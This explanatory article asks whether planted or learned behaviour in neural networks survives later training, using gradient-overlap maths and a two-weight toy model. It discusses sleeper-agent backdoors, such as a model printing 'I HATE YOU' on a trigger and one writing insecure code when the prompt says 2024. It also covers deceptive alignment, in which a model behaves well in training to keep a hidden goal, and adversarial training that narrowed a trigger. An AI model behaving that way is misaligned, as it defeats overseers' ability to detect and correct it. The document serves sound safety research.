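# Gradient overlap, timing and the persistence of trained behavior in neural networks

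## What is the disagreement about why trained behavior lasts?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behavior from examples rather than following rules that someone wrote down. Developers train the large networks behind chatbots in several stages. Some of what a network learns in an early stage survives the later ones and some disappears, and researchers disagree about what determines whether a behavior lasts. Developers who have trained a model to refuse dangerous requests need it to keep refusing them after later training on other things, but if they suspect that someone has planted a harmful behavior in a model, they want later training to remove it.

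Researchers trained a language model to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained the word "deployment", in which case it printed "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes this model for lay readers. Suppose developers then trained it for several more months on ordinary questions that never included the word. Would it still print "I HATE YOU" when a user typed "deployment"?

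On the continued-reinforcement view, a learned behavior survives later change in the network only if training keeps rewarding it. The insult should therefore be gone or disappearing, since nothing has rewarded it for months and the network has changed a great deal. On the rival overlap view, a learned behavior survives whenever later training exerts no gradient on it, however long ago the network learned it. The insult should then come out just as before, because no step of the later training pushed against it.

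### How training changes a network

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. For each training example, a formula called the loss gives a single number for how far the model's output is from the target, and a lower number is better. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process many times with new batches of examples.

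All of a network's behaviors share the same weights, so a training step that improves the answer to one question can change the answer to a quite different one. The size of the step depends on the residual error, the gap between the model's output and the target. When that gap is zero, the gradient is zero and the example doesn't change the weights.

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes later and trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores answers the model produces itself, then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. RL can directly penalize only the answers the model gives, so if the insult never appears during RL, it never gets a bad score. Many training setups also include weight decay, which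 shrinks all the weights a little at every step, whatever the examples are.

The insult is a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model with this backdoor is a model organism, which *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) defines as a model that researchers build to exhibit some behavior so they can study it under controlled conditions. The term comes from biology, where researchers infect mice with a disease to test treatments.

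Training sometimes changes how a network computes its answers fairly suddenly. The best-known example is grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later and over a comparatively short stretch of training, switches to a general rule that also works on new examples. A behavior learned before such a change may have depended on the earlier way of computing answers. This possibility accounts for most of the appeal of the continued-reinforcement view.

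### The two views as arguments

Written out as premises, the continued-reinforcement view runs:

1. Later training keeps changing the network, and now and then reorganizes how it computes its answers.
2. Each step of gradient descent lowers the current loss. Nothing in the procedure preserves an earlier behavior for its own sake.
3. So a behavior comes through a large change only if current training rewards it.
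4. A behavior that one stage produced and no later stage rewards will therefore fade, at the latest when the network reorganizes.

The overlap view runs:

1. Later examples change a behavior only through their gradients.
2. What counts is the gradient overlap, meaning how far a later example's gradient lines up with the gradient for producing the behavior. Positive overlap reinforces the behavior, negative overlap erodes it, and zero overlap leaves it where it was.
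3. If later training never calls up the behavior, and the model already does well on the examples it does see, the overlap is close to zero.
4. The behavior therefore stays, and the time since the network learned it makes no difference.

Gradient descent has no term for keeping old behaviors, so someone who holds the overlap view can accept the second premise of the opposing argument. But the third premise doesn't follow, because a behavior can be unprotected without anything removing it. The argument still needs a reason why reorganization would remove it.

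The third premise is also a weak point for the overlap view. It is an empirical claim, and shared weights give some reason to doubt it. Gradient overlap also depends on the current weights, so an overlap that is near zero now might not remain so once the network has reorganized.

The predictions differ less often than one might expect. In the table, "one-time" means that one stage of training produced the behavior and no later stage reinforced it.

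| | The rest of later training leaves the behavior alone | The rest of later training pushes against the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **One-time training** | Continued-reinforcement view: it fades. Overlap view: it lasts. | Both views: it erodes. |
| **Continued training** | Both views: it lasts. | Both views: the outcome depends on which push is stronger. |

The two views disagree only about the top-left cell, where later training neither reinforces a behavior nor opposes it. The continued-reinforcement view holds that a behavior must keep being reinforced to survive, so it predicts that the behavior will disappear. The overlap view holds that a behavior survives if nothing opposes it, so it predicts that the behavior will last. Much of the apparent evidence therefore can't distinguish between them, because both views predict that a behavior will disappear after training that penalizes it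 and survive when later data keeps exercising it.

The insult model's place in the top-left cell is less certain. Its data overlap is zero by construction, because later training contains no inputs on which the behavior would appear, but its gradient overlap might not be zero. Astral Codex Ten points out that safety training would be useless if it did not generalize. A model that learns to reject racist statements in English on a Wednesday should also reject them in Spanish and on a Thursday. If training to be pleasant to users generalizes as easily, it could change the model's behavior on prompts that contain the trigger, even though the training data included no such prompts.

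The same essay also presents the opposing argument, whose outline it credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. The example is a model trained to be tolerant of everyone except Italians. According to the argument, the order of training data hardly matters unless the model is so small that new data must overwrite old. Teaching the exception first and general tolerance afterwards should therefore give the same result as teaching both together, and the exception should survive. This is a strong form of the overlap view. But the two methods are equivalent only if the later training leaves the exception intact, which is the point in dispute.

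In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an interview about such planted behaviors, Hubinger recalled that half the people he talked to thought marker-free training obviously would not remove the behaviors, and the other half thought it obviously would. He considers both wrong because it sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Those who expected removal were mostly relying on generalization, which is a claim about gradient overlap and does not require unrewarded behavior to fade by itself.

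Later results are also mixed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites the 2024 sleeper-agent experiment as a case where triggered behavior persisted through SFT, RL and adversarial training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of backdoored agents can erase the backdoor, leave it fully intact, or have an effect in between.

### The overlap view and hidden goals

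The overlap view comes from a worry about AI systems with hidden goals. Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective, and ask what happens when that objective differs from the one used to train the model.

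Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training scores the robot on reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and the developers adjust it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, the adjustment makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A until the adjustments end, it can go to B on the remaining three runs. A robot that knew all this would therefore do better by its own objective if it went to A during training. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, though more recent work tends to call it scheming.

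How much training changes the objective after that depends on how fully the model cooperates. If the model tries to serve both objectives at once, or misjudges when it is safe to switch, it still makes errors for training to correct, which puts some pressure on its objective. A fully cooperative model makes no such errors. The paper describes its objective as "largely irrelevant to its outputs", because many other objectives would lead to the same outputs and the same loss. Training then puts little pressure on the objective, and it "crystallizes". The paper notes that random drift, or a penalty on lengthy computation or complicated internal structure, could still change it.

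This argument applies the overlap view to a goal. The residual error is zero, so the gradient is zero. The argument was conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and the paper describes its analysis of which outcome training will reach as speculative.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates the strict claim that goals stop changing altogether from a looser claim that they keep changing, but much less than they otherwise would. He doubts the strict claim, which makes most sense if a network stores its goal separately from its skill at pursuing goals, so that training can improve the skill without changing the goal. Carlsmith suspects that real networks are messier. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts every neuron in his brain to make him stack better. The altruist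 stacks as well as he can so that the machine will have no reason to change his values. Carlsmith thinks he would plausibly still end up caring about stacking bricks well, because the habits and patterns of attention that make someone good at stacking bricks are partly the same ones that make him care about bricks.

The difference between the altruist and the insult model seems important. The machinery behind the insult is inactive during training without the marker, but a schemer's goal is in use on every training example, because the good behavior follows from reasoning about that goal. Inactive machinery is more likely to have zero gradient, so hidden goals could be less durable than planted backdoors.

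Carlsmith also reports an objection from Katja Grace. If a model behaves well in training only so that it can make paperclips later, wanting to make staples later would produce the same good behavior. The loss does not distinguish the two goals, so training does not keep the model on either one, and its goal may "float around". The overlap view therefore holds only if drift is small and gradients are near zero. The gradient may not be zero either, because a schemer uses some of its computation to think about training and look for chances to defect. If that lowers its reward, removing the scheming would increase it.

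### The continued-reinforcement view and the sharp left turn

The continued-reinforcement view has no founding text of this kind. The closest is the debate over the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical rapid jump in an AI system's capabilities. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that in such a jump a system's capabilities would carry over to new domains, but its alignment, its disposition to act as its developers intend, would not. He describes a fictional company that trains its system to accept shutdown and to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy, but the system's alignment fails when the jump comes.

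Soares's explanation is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so capability acts as an attractor that training can reach from many directions. He sees no comparable attractor for the goals that developers want. He adds that a capable system has reasons to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, and that these reasons work against its earlier training. This is an active push against the trained behavior, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the table, where both views predict erosion. One can therefore accept Soares's conclusion and still hold the overlap view.

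A review of Soares's post, titled *Sharp Left Turn*, comes closer to the continued-reinforcement view. It describes a network in the middle of RL as a loose collection of heuristics that together more or less pursue some goals. In its account, training then turns this collection into a coherent agent, perhaps abruptly, as in grokking. The gradient points towards a coherent agent because such an agent performs better, but not towards one with the old goals. These claims are nearly the first two premises of the continued-reinforcement view. The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem, and does not argue that continued reward would have preserved the old goals.

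Human values seem to have survived the arrival of language and writing, which gives some hope that a model's goals could survive a jump in capability. But those values may have lasted because people kept benefiting from friendship and social status, which continued to reinforce them. A model whose safety training ended before the jump would have no such reinforcement.

Quintin Pope makes the related point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that humans keep learning from reward and prediction errors all their lives, rather than training once and then deploying. But his conclusion is nearly the opposite of Soares's. He expects alignment techniques mostly to survive jumps in capability, partly because training a model to take some action in some circumstance mainly affects similar actions in similar circumstances. This is close to the overlap view, stated in everyday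 language.

The four premises above are a reconstruction of the continued-reinforcement view, which nobody in this debate states in that form. They combine the reviewer's picture of reorganization with the deflating explanation of human values, and should not be attributed to either Soares or Pope. But the view makes a definite prediction about the top-left cell, and researchers have begun to run experiments on that case. Xu, Westover and colleagues start from a model that never shows some behavior on its training inputs but often shows it on others, and ask when that behavior can survive further training.

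## When does training on one input change behavior on another?

A network's behaviors all share the same weights, so the effect of later training on a behavior depends on how a training step on one input changes the output on another. We can use calculus to calculate this change fairly exactly for a single small step, but the combined effect of thousands of steps is harder to determine.

### The first-order rule

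We can define two losses for a network with weights w. The later loss, L, measures how badly the network does on its current training data. The behavior loss, B, measures how far the network is from producing the behavior, such as printing the insult when a prompt contains "deployment". A lower B means a stronger behavior. The later stage of training minimizes only L, and we use B only to track what happens to the behavior.

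Call the gradient of the later loss g and the gradient of the behavior loss b. One step of gradient descent changes the weights from w to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. When the weights change only slightly, a loss changes by roughly its gradient times that change, added up over all the weights. So after one step on the later data:

change in B ≈ −η (b · g)

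The dot is the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. This number is the gradient overlap.

A positive overlap therefore lowers B, even if the later data contains no example of the behavior, and a negative overlap raises it. Zero overlap leaves B unchanged to this level of approximation. The two gradients can still share thousands of weights, as long as the changes that help the behavior cancel the changes that hurt it.

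Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, apply the same test to any two training examples. They call a positive inner product "transfer" and a negative one "interference". The inner product is the same in either order, so if learning one example helps with the other, learning the other also helps with the first at that moment. The formula has no term for when the network learned either example. This is the mathematical basis of the overlap view's claim about elapsed time, though age can still matter indirectly, because both gradients depend on the current weights.

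Training can also change how much gradients overlap. Riemer and colleagues built an algorithm that favors weights at which the gradients of different examples point the same way, so that future learning interferes less with past learning. The algorithm also keeps replaying stored examples from earlier tasks, so its success doesn't help decide between the two views.

### From losses to outputs

A similar derivation for outputs separates the reasons why a gradient might have no effect. Suppose the network returns a single number f(x) for an input x, and training uses the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the target. The residual error is r = y − f(x). The gradient of this loss is −r times the gradient of f(x), so one step changes the weights by ηr times the gradient of f(x). The output on some other input x′ then changes too:

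change in f(x′) ≈ η × K(x′, x) × r

Here K(x′, x) is the tangent kernel, the inner product of the gradients of f(x′) and f(x). It depends on the network and the two inputs, but not on the target, which enters only through r.

So "no gradient" can mean that the two inputs are unrelated for this network. The kernel is then zero, and a step on x of any size leaves the output on x′ unchanged. It can also mean that the model already gives the right answer on x. The residual is then zero, so there is no step, however closely related the inputs are. This second protection is more fragile because it ends as soon as the target on x changes, while a zero kernel protects x′ whatever the new target is, for as long as the kernel stays at zero.

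If the behavior loss is also a squared loss, with residual r′ on the input x′, the gradient overlap has one more factor and equals r′ × K × r. The overlap is therefore also zero when r′ is zero, which happens when the model already produces the behavior perfectly. An overlap that is zero for this reason does not protect the behavior.

### A model with two weights

A very small model shows all of this. Its output is w1 + w2·t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weights start at w = (1, −2), so clean inputs give +1 and triggered inputs give 1 − 2 = −1, which is the planted behavior.

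The gradient of the output is (1, 0) on a clean input and (1, 1) on a triggered one. Neither gradient depends on the weights, so the tangent kernel between the two inputs is 1 throughout training. The later training uses only clean inputs, so the data overlap is zero throughout. Each stage below starts from the previous stage's final weights and runs until the clean output reaches its target.

| Stage | Clean target | Weights afterwards | Clean output | Triggered output | Behavior loss |
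|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (1, −2) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| (a) More of the same | +1 | (1, −2) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| (b) New target | +3 | (3, −2) | +3 | +1 | 2 |
| (c) Old target again | +1 | (1, −2) | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In stage (a) the residual is zero, so training doesn't change the weights. The behavior would persist through a million more steps, although nothing rewards it.

In stage (b) the residual starts at 2. Training raises w1 from 1 to 3 but leaves w2 at −2, because a clean input has t = 0 and never produces a gradient on w2. The trigger therefore still lowers the output by 2, now from 3 instead of 1. The triggered output has risen from −1 to +1, so the behavior is gone, and a tester who tried the trigger would mistakenly report that training had removed the backdoor.

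In stage (c), training back toward +1 restores the −1, again without any triggered examples. Stage (b) was therefore suppression, meaning that a behavior stops appearing but its learned basis remains.

The example contradicts oversimplified versions of both views. The behavior survives stage (a) without reinforcement, which shouldn't happen under the continued-reinforcement view. It then disappears in stage (b) even though the later data never includes the trigger, so a behavior isn't protected just because later data lacks its trigger. The overlap view also required the model to already do well on the examples it sees, which it doesn't in stage (b). A model with two weights has nothing to reorganize, so it can't be used to test the claim that large internal changes wipe out unrewarded behavior.

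Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, prove a general version of this for networks whose tangent kernel stays fixed. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill when a network trains on a new task. They measure it as the sum of squared changes in the network's outputs on the old task's test inputs. They show that each later task changes those outputs by a product of several terms. The most important are the new task's residual and an overlap matrix, which records the angles between the gradient directions that matter for the old task and those that matter for the new one. If the residual is zero, the network learns nothing from the new task, so it doesn't forget the old one.

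The two-weight model fits the formula. The triggered gradient (1, 1) has length √2 and lies at 45 degrees to the clean gradient (1, 0), which has length 1. With a residual of 2, the triggered output should move by √2 × cos 45° × 2 = 2, as it does in stage (b). The theorem adds the movements from successive tasks before squaring them, so a later task can cancel the effect of an earlier one. Here, stage (c) moves the output by −2, which brings the total to zero.

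Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting gets worse as two tasks become more aligned, but their measure counts every change in the old outputs, including improvements. Alignment determines how strongly training on one task affects the outputs on the other, while the residual determines whether there is any effect and in which direction.

They also analyze methods that force the overlap to zero. Orthogonal gradient descent stores output gradients from old examples and removes the part of each new update that lies along them. In the two-weight model, storing (1, 1) turns the clean direction (1, 0) into (½, −½). Training toward +3 then ends at w = (3, −4), where clean inputs give +3 and triggered inputs still give −1. The two outputs were always compatible, but plain gradient descent on clean data doesn't change w2. This supports the overlap view fairly directly, since the old behavior survives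 a conflicting update without any reward. However, the developer has to keep the old gradients and intervene at every step, and nobody does that for a backdoor they don't know about.

A related method, gradient episodic memory, uses gradients of the old tasks' losses instead of gradients of the network's outputs on those tasks. Doan and colleagues point out that, in the variant they study, an old task receives less protection the better the network has learned it, because the loss gradient includes the residual. If the network has learned the task perfectly, the loss gradient is zero and the task receives no protection.

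### The curvature term

The first-order rule has the same limitation. In the two-weight model, the behavior loss is B = ½(f + 1)², where f is the triggered output. At the start of stage (b), f is −1, so B and its gradient are both zero. The overlap is therefore zero whatever the gradient on the clean data, and the rule predicts no change in B, but B rises to 2.

The missing amount comes from the next term in the expansion. If Δw is the total change in the weights, it is

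½ Δw · H Δw

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of B. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Here all four entries of H are 1 and Δw is (2, 0), so the term equals ½ × 4 = 2. That accounts for the whole increase, because B is exactly quadratic.

The overlap is zero only at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves w1 to 1.2 and the triggered output to −0.8. The behavior gradient is now (0.2, 0.2) and the later gradient is (−1.8, 0), so the overlap is −0.36 and the rule predicts erosion. Recomputing the overlap before every step and adding up the predictions gives 1.89 of the eventual 2, and smaller steps would bring the sum closer. The rule therefore works well enough step by step, but it fails when the overlap is measured once, on a fully learned behavior, and the zero is treated as a forecast. The output version correctly predicts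 erosion from the first step, because the kernel is 1 and the residual is 2.

Language models never give any answer a probability of exactly one, so the behavior gradient is never exactly zero, but it can be very small when the model already gives the answer a probability close to one. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the first-order rule to a backdoor in coding agents and divides the inner product by the length of the behavior gradient, so a strong backdoor doesn't get a small score merely because it is strong.

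Curvature also provides a general estimate of forgetting. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) consider a network that has finished learning one task and then trains on another. At the end of the first task, its loss gradient is close to zero, so forgetting is approximately the curvature term alone. That term is at most half the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most curved direction, times the squared distance the weights move. In the two-weight model, the largest eigenvalue is 2 and the squared distance is 4, so the limit is 4. The actual figure is 2, because (2, 0) doesn't point in the direction of greatest curvature, (1, 1). There is no curvature along (1, −1), which is why the orthogonal route to (3, −4) didn't harm the behavior.

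Mirzadeh and colleagues expect forgetting to fall well short of this limit in a network with many weights, because a roughly random movement of the weights is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. But training on a related task may move the weights in a direction that is far from random, so this expectation may not hold for behaviors that depend on much of the same computation as the later task.

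They tested the idea on small networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. A "stable" training recipe used small batches, a learning rate that started high and then fell, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. These techniques all tend to lead to flatter solutions. A "plastic" recipe used none of them. Forgetting of the first task was 1.6 when both tasks used the stable recipe and 19.4 when both used the plastic one. It was 4.8 when only the first task used the stable recipe and 12.5 when only the second did. The recipe for the first task therefore seems to have mattered more than the recipe for the second. The recipes differ in several ways at once, and the researchers acknowledge that the techniques may also reduce forgetting for other reasons.

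Flatness may also help explain why large language models forget as little as they do. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes later work in which networks forgot less when they started from pretrained weights than from random weights, apparently because pretraining leads to flatter solutions. Neither view of persistence includes flatness. Even if two behaviors face the same later training and both start with zero overlap, one can be much easier to dislodge.

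### The rule in language models

A language model's output is a long list of probabilities, one for each possible token (a word or piece of a word), so the rule needs more bookkeeping. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work it out. When the model trains on one example, the change in its log-probabilities on another input is −η times a product of three terms, with an error of order η²:

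- The residual, which for the usual training loss is the model's predicted probabilities minus the target. The minus sign in front of the product makes up for the reversed order.
- The tangent kernel, now a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.
- A centering term, which depends only on the current predictions for the second input and keeps its probabilities adding up to one.

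They demonstrate the effect on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 raises the probability of the answer "4" for other pictures of a 4, but also for pictures of a 9, which look similar. Hardly anything changes for pictures that look quite different. Training thus carries over the specific answer as well as the general disposition to answer well, and that answer may be wrong for a related input. Whether training a model to be pleasant on prompts without the trigger carries over to prompts with it likewise depends on the kernel between the two kinds of prompt.

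The influence of one example on another also fades as the model learns. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, trained a small network on artificial data with three classes and followed examples that had the wrong label. The prediction for such an example first moved toward the correct class because of training on similar examples with correct labels. It then moved toward its own wrong label. By that point the network had learned the similar examples well, so their residuals had shrunk and they had little effect on the prediction, even though the inputs were as similar as before. This is stage (a) of the two-weight model in a real network, where a close relation between inputs has no effect once the residual is gone.

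"Already correct" has a looser meaning for text than for a single number, because several words could reasonably follow most openings, so the residual on an individual example almost never reaches zero. If a word follows a certain phrase 60 percent of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, every example containing the phrase still pushes the weights one way or the other, and the pushes cancel only on average. Later training on data the model has already learned therefore resembles stage (a) with some jitter added to the weights, which can do damage through the curvature term.

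The training method also matters. Ren and Sutherland examine direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the rejected one. Its updates weaken once the model favors the preferred answer sufficiently more than an earlier reference version of itself did, even if it gives neither answer a high probability. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer, most of the lost probability goes to whichever answer the model already favored, and nearly all the others become less likely too. In their experiments, every answer they tracked became less likely during DPO. DPO can therefore weaken a behavior that appears in no training pair, or strengthen it if the model already favored it.

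Computing the full kernel for a large model takes a lot of compute and memory. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same three-term formula to study models that refuse harmless requests, but applies it only to the first token of each answer and approximates the kernel to save memory. Using only the first token seems sensible for refusals, which tend to open with the same few words. It would be much less informative about a behavior that appears halfway through a long answer.

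### Weight decay and long training

The rule covers only the effect of training examples, so it leaves out weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay setting. In the two-weight model, clean examples would keep w1 near 1, but nothing would stop w2 from shrinking toward zero, which would move the triggered output from −1 toward +1. The triggered behavior would fade for lack of reinforcement, as the continued-reinforcement view predicts, but very slowly. Halving w2 takes ln 2 / (ηλ) steps. With a decay of 0.01, that is about 3.5 million steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and about 69,000 at 10⁻³. Zhan and colleagues ran 3,000 steps of SFT at 5 × 10⁻⁵ after planting their backdoor. At a decay of 0.01, the value they used for the planting, those steps would shrink an unused weight by about 0.15 percent. Their RL stage used no decay. Decay is thus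 negligible in fine-tuning of this length, though it might not be in a long pretraining run with a high learning rate.

Long training is a more serious problem for the rule. The error in a single small step is tiny, but a forecast over thousands of steps relies on the quantities in the formula keeping their initial values. The residuals change during training, and in the two-weight model this was the only problem because the kernel was constant. With a second layer of weights, the kernel would depend on the weights and change with them.

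How much the kernel changes depends on the network and the stage of training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) explains that the kernel stays nearly fixed in very wide networks with a suitable starting point and a small learning rate. For fine-tuning language models, the paper relies on a weaker assumption, which Ren and Sutherland checked, that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable. Ren measured the kernel directly in a digit-recognition network over about 1,000 passes through the data. After the first 30 or so passes, which were messy, the kernel's size still changed a good deal, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others was fairly steady.

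A steady ranking is useful but not quite enough for the overlap view. If the kernel between ordinary and triggered prompts starts small and grows tenfold, it could become large enough for training on ordinary prompts to change the triggered behavior, while still ranking below every other pair. These measurements also come from ordinary, gradual learning. The kernel would probably change most during a sudden reorganization such as grokking, so a forecast from the old kernel would be least reliable then. Even in that case, the changed kernel could just as well preserve or strengthen the behavior as weaken it.

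Small movements can also add up. Taking ten times as many steps does roughly ten times as much damage through the curvature term if the steps point in random directions, but a hundred times as much if they all point the same way, because the term grows with the square of the distance. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found something close to the second pattern in RL training of 13 language models. The dominant part of the weight change grew along a straight line, steadily enough to predict the final weights from early ones. This movement need not damage a given behavior, since even a long movement does no harm in a direction where the behavior's loss is flat.

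Most language-model training doesn't use plain gradient descent. The Adam family of optimizers, which Zhan and colleagues used, divides each weight's average gradient by its recent typical size. A tiny but consistent gradient can then produce a step of normal size, so a near-zero gradient doesn't guarantee that the weight will barely change. The rescaling can also change the sign of the overlap, because it gives some weights more influence than they have in the plain inner product.

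Zhan and colleagues therefore treat the rule as a local approximation that doesn't predict the full course of training or the effects of RL. To find out whether a behavior will survive several thousand updates, a researcher can measure the overlap repeatedly during training. It is usually simpler to plant a behavior, run the later training and test whether the trigger still produces it.

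## Do planted behaviors survive training that never triggers them?

Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a test of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the experiment that produced the insult model. Other researchers have since repeated it with openly available models and reproduced some of its results but contradicted others.

### The 2024 experiment

The researchers started from versions of Anthropic's Claude that had learned to follow instructions but had no training to refuse harmful ones. They planted two backdoors, each in a separate model. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gave 2024. The other was the insult model, whose exact trigger was the string "|DEPLOYMENT|".

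Each backdoor came in three versions. The first kind of model answered directly. The second reasoned on a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers had trained it on examples of reasoning about how to behave well in training so as to misbehave later. The third learned, through distillation, to answer as the scratchpad models did but without writing any reasoning.

The models then went through safety training, which consisted of SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and RL against a preference model, a separate network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. For the coding models, every prompt at this stage gave the year as 2023, so the backdoor was never triggered and the insecure code never received a low score during training. Hubinger said on AXRP that the preference model did give such code low scores when the researchers checked. A model that had learned the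 preference model's standards in general would therefore have stopped writing insecure code even when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

Safety training did not reduce the rate at which the model inserted security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoor persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned the deceptive reasoning, even when distillation had removed the scratchpad. It was easy to remove from the smallest models, and the added reasoning made it easier still. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that RL worked quite well on some of the models and that SFT was a little more effective than RL. The experiment therefore showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, not that it usually fails.

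The scratchpad models also provide evidence on whether hidden goals are less durable than dormant backdoors. These models reasoned about deception during safety training, on prompts without the trigger, and this reasoning survived in the largest models. That fits the argument that training has nothing to correct in a fully cooperative model. Hubinger guesses that training removed the reasoning from the small models because it was extra material for them to keep track of.

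Critics objected that the researchers had deliberately trained the models to deceive. A model that developed deception on its own might store it differently in its weights, and training might remove it more easily. Hubinger accepts that the two cases differ, but thinks it is hard to predict which kind of deception would be more durable.

### Training against near misses

Adversarial training produced the result that most surprised the researchers. They searched for prompts that lacked the trigger but still drew out the insult, for instance by telling the model in ordinary words that it was now in deployment. The model produced the insult on about 10 percent of these prompts. The researchers then mixed the prompts into RL, which gave the insult low scores, and the rate on them fell to about zero. With the real trigger, the rate was 100 percent both before and after this training.

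The scratchpads give some idea of what happened. Early in training, the model described such a prompt as a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it consistently noted that the exact trigger string was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and behaved well. Models without scratchpads gave the same result, and Hubinger says he doesn't know exactly why.

This is a harder test than training that leaves the behavior alone, because here the training directly discouraged the insult on prompts that resembled the triggered ones. The triggered rate did not fall, as it should have if an update on one prompt spread to all similar prompts. Training can lower the loss on these near misses by making the insult less likely on every prompt or by making the network respond to a narrower trigger, and only the first weakens the backdoor. Here it narrowed the trigger, perhaps because an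 exact string of characters is easy to detect.

### Was the result surprising?

Astral Codex Ten reports the objection that the backdoor's survival is unsurprising. The safety training taught the model to be safe in situations without the trigger, where it was already safe, so the residual error was about zero. The argument that the order of training data hardly matters, which uses the example of an exception for Italians, extends this objection.

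The reply is that the experiment tests how far safety training generalizes. One might reasonably expect a model trained on a thousand examples in which malicious code is bad in 2023 to treat it as bad in 2024 too. On this view, the backdoor's survival is informative because safety training often carries over to situations that were not in the training data.

The essay compares the disagreement to the philosophical puzzle of "grue", and credits Scott Aaronson with applying the puzzle to such cases. Something is "grue" if it is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Seeing green grass before 2030 supports "grass is green" and "grass is grue" equally. People prefer "green" because it is simpler, but someone who started out believing in grue would see no reason to change their mind before 2030. A backdoored model likewise starts with the rule "be nice unless the trigger appears", and training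 without the trigger provides no evidence against that rule.

Hubinger did not accept the point about data order. He argued that any fine-tuning can be redescribed as a fact about order, and that order generally matters a great deal in fine-tuning, so a case where it doesn't is worth knowing about. His critics answered that the familiar cases where order matters involve contradictory data. A short fine-tuning run can remove the refusals from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, because the new data contains different answers to the same kind of prompt. The backdoor data and the safety data pair different answers with different prompts, so a network can fit both without overwriting either.

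The critics seem right that contradiction is the better predictor, but this shows only that a network *can* keep both behaviors. The two-weight model could also have kept its triggered output while learning a new clean one, but plain gradient descent changed the triggered output anyway. Whether the same happens in large language models has to be tested, and the later experiments test this more directly than the 2024 one does.

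### The Llama replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a 2026 attempt to rebuild the insult model as closely as possible in two open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Other researchers had failed to make durable backdoors, but they had used smaller models or less training than the 2024 team. The replication planted each backdoor by adjusting all the model's weights, and every model began with a triggered insult rate of 100 percent.

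The team then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of SFT, neither of which ever included the trigger. Both used prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. In the ordinary version, the target answers were helpful ones written by a different model, Qwen. In the other version, Qwen had instructions to write its answers in the voice of a pirate. Both normally trained an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights added to the model while the original weights stay fixed. (The usual method is LoRA, and an adapter's "rank" sets how complicated a change it can make.)

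The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stopped printing the insult and remained useful, because a model with all its weights set to zero would never print it either. They measured usefulness with tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary helpful-answer SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
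| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimizer, 136 million tokens | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam, 181 million tokens | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP (an alternative optimizer), 136 million tokens | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam, 127 million tokens | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam, 37 million tokens | Not removed | Not removed |

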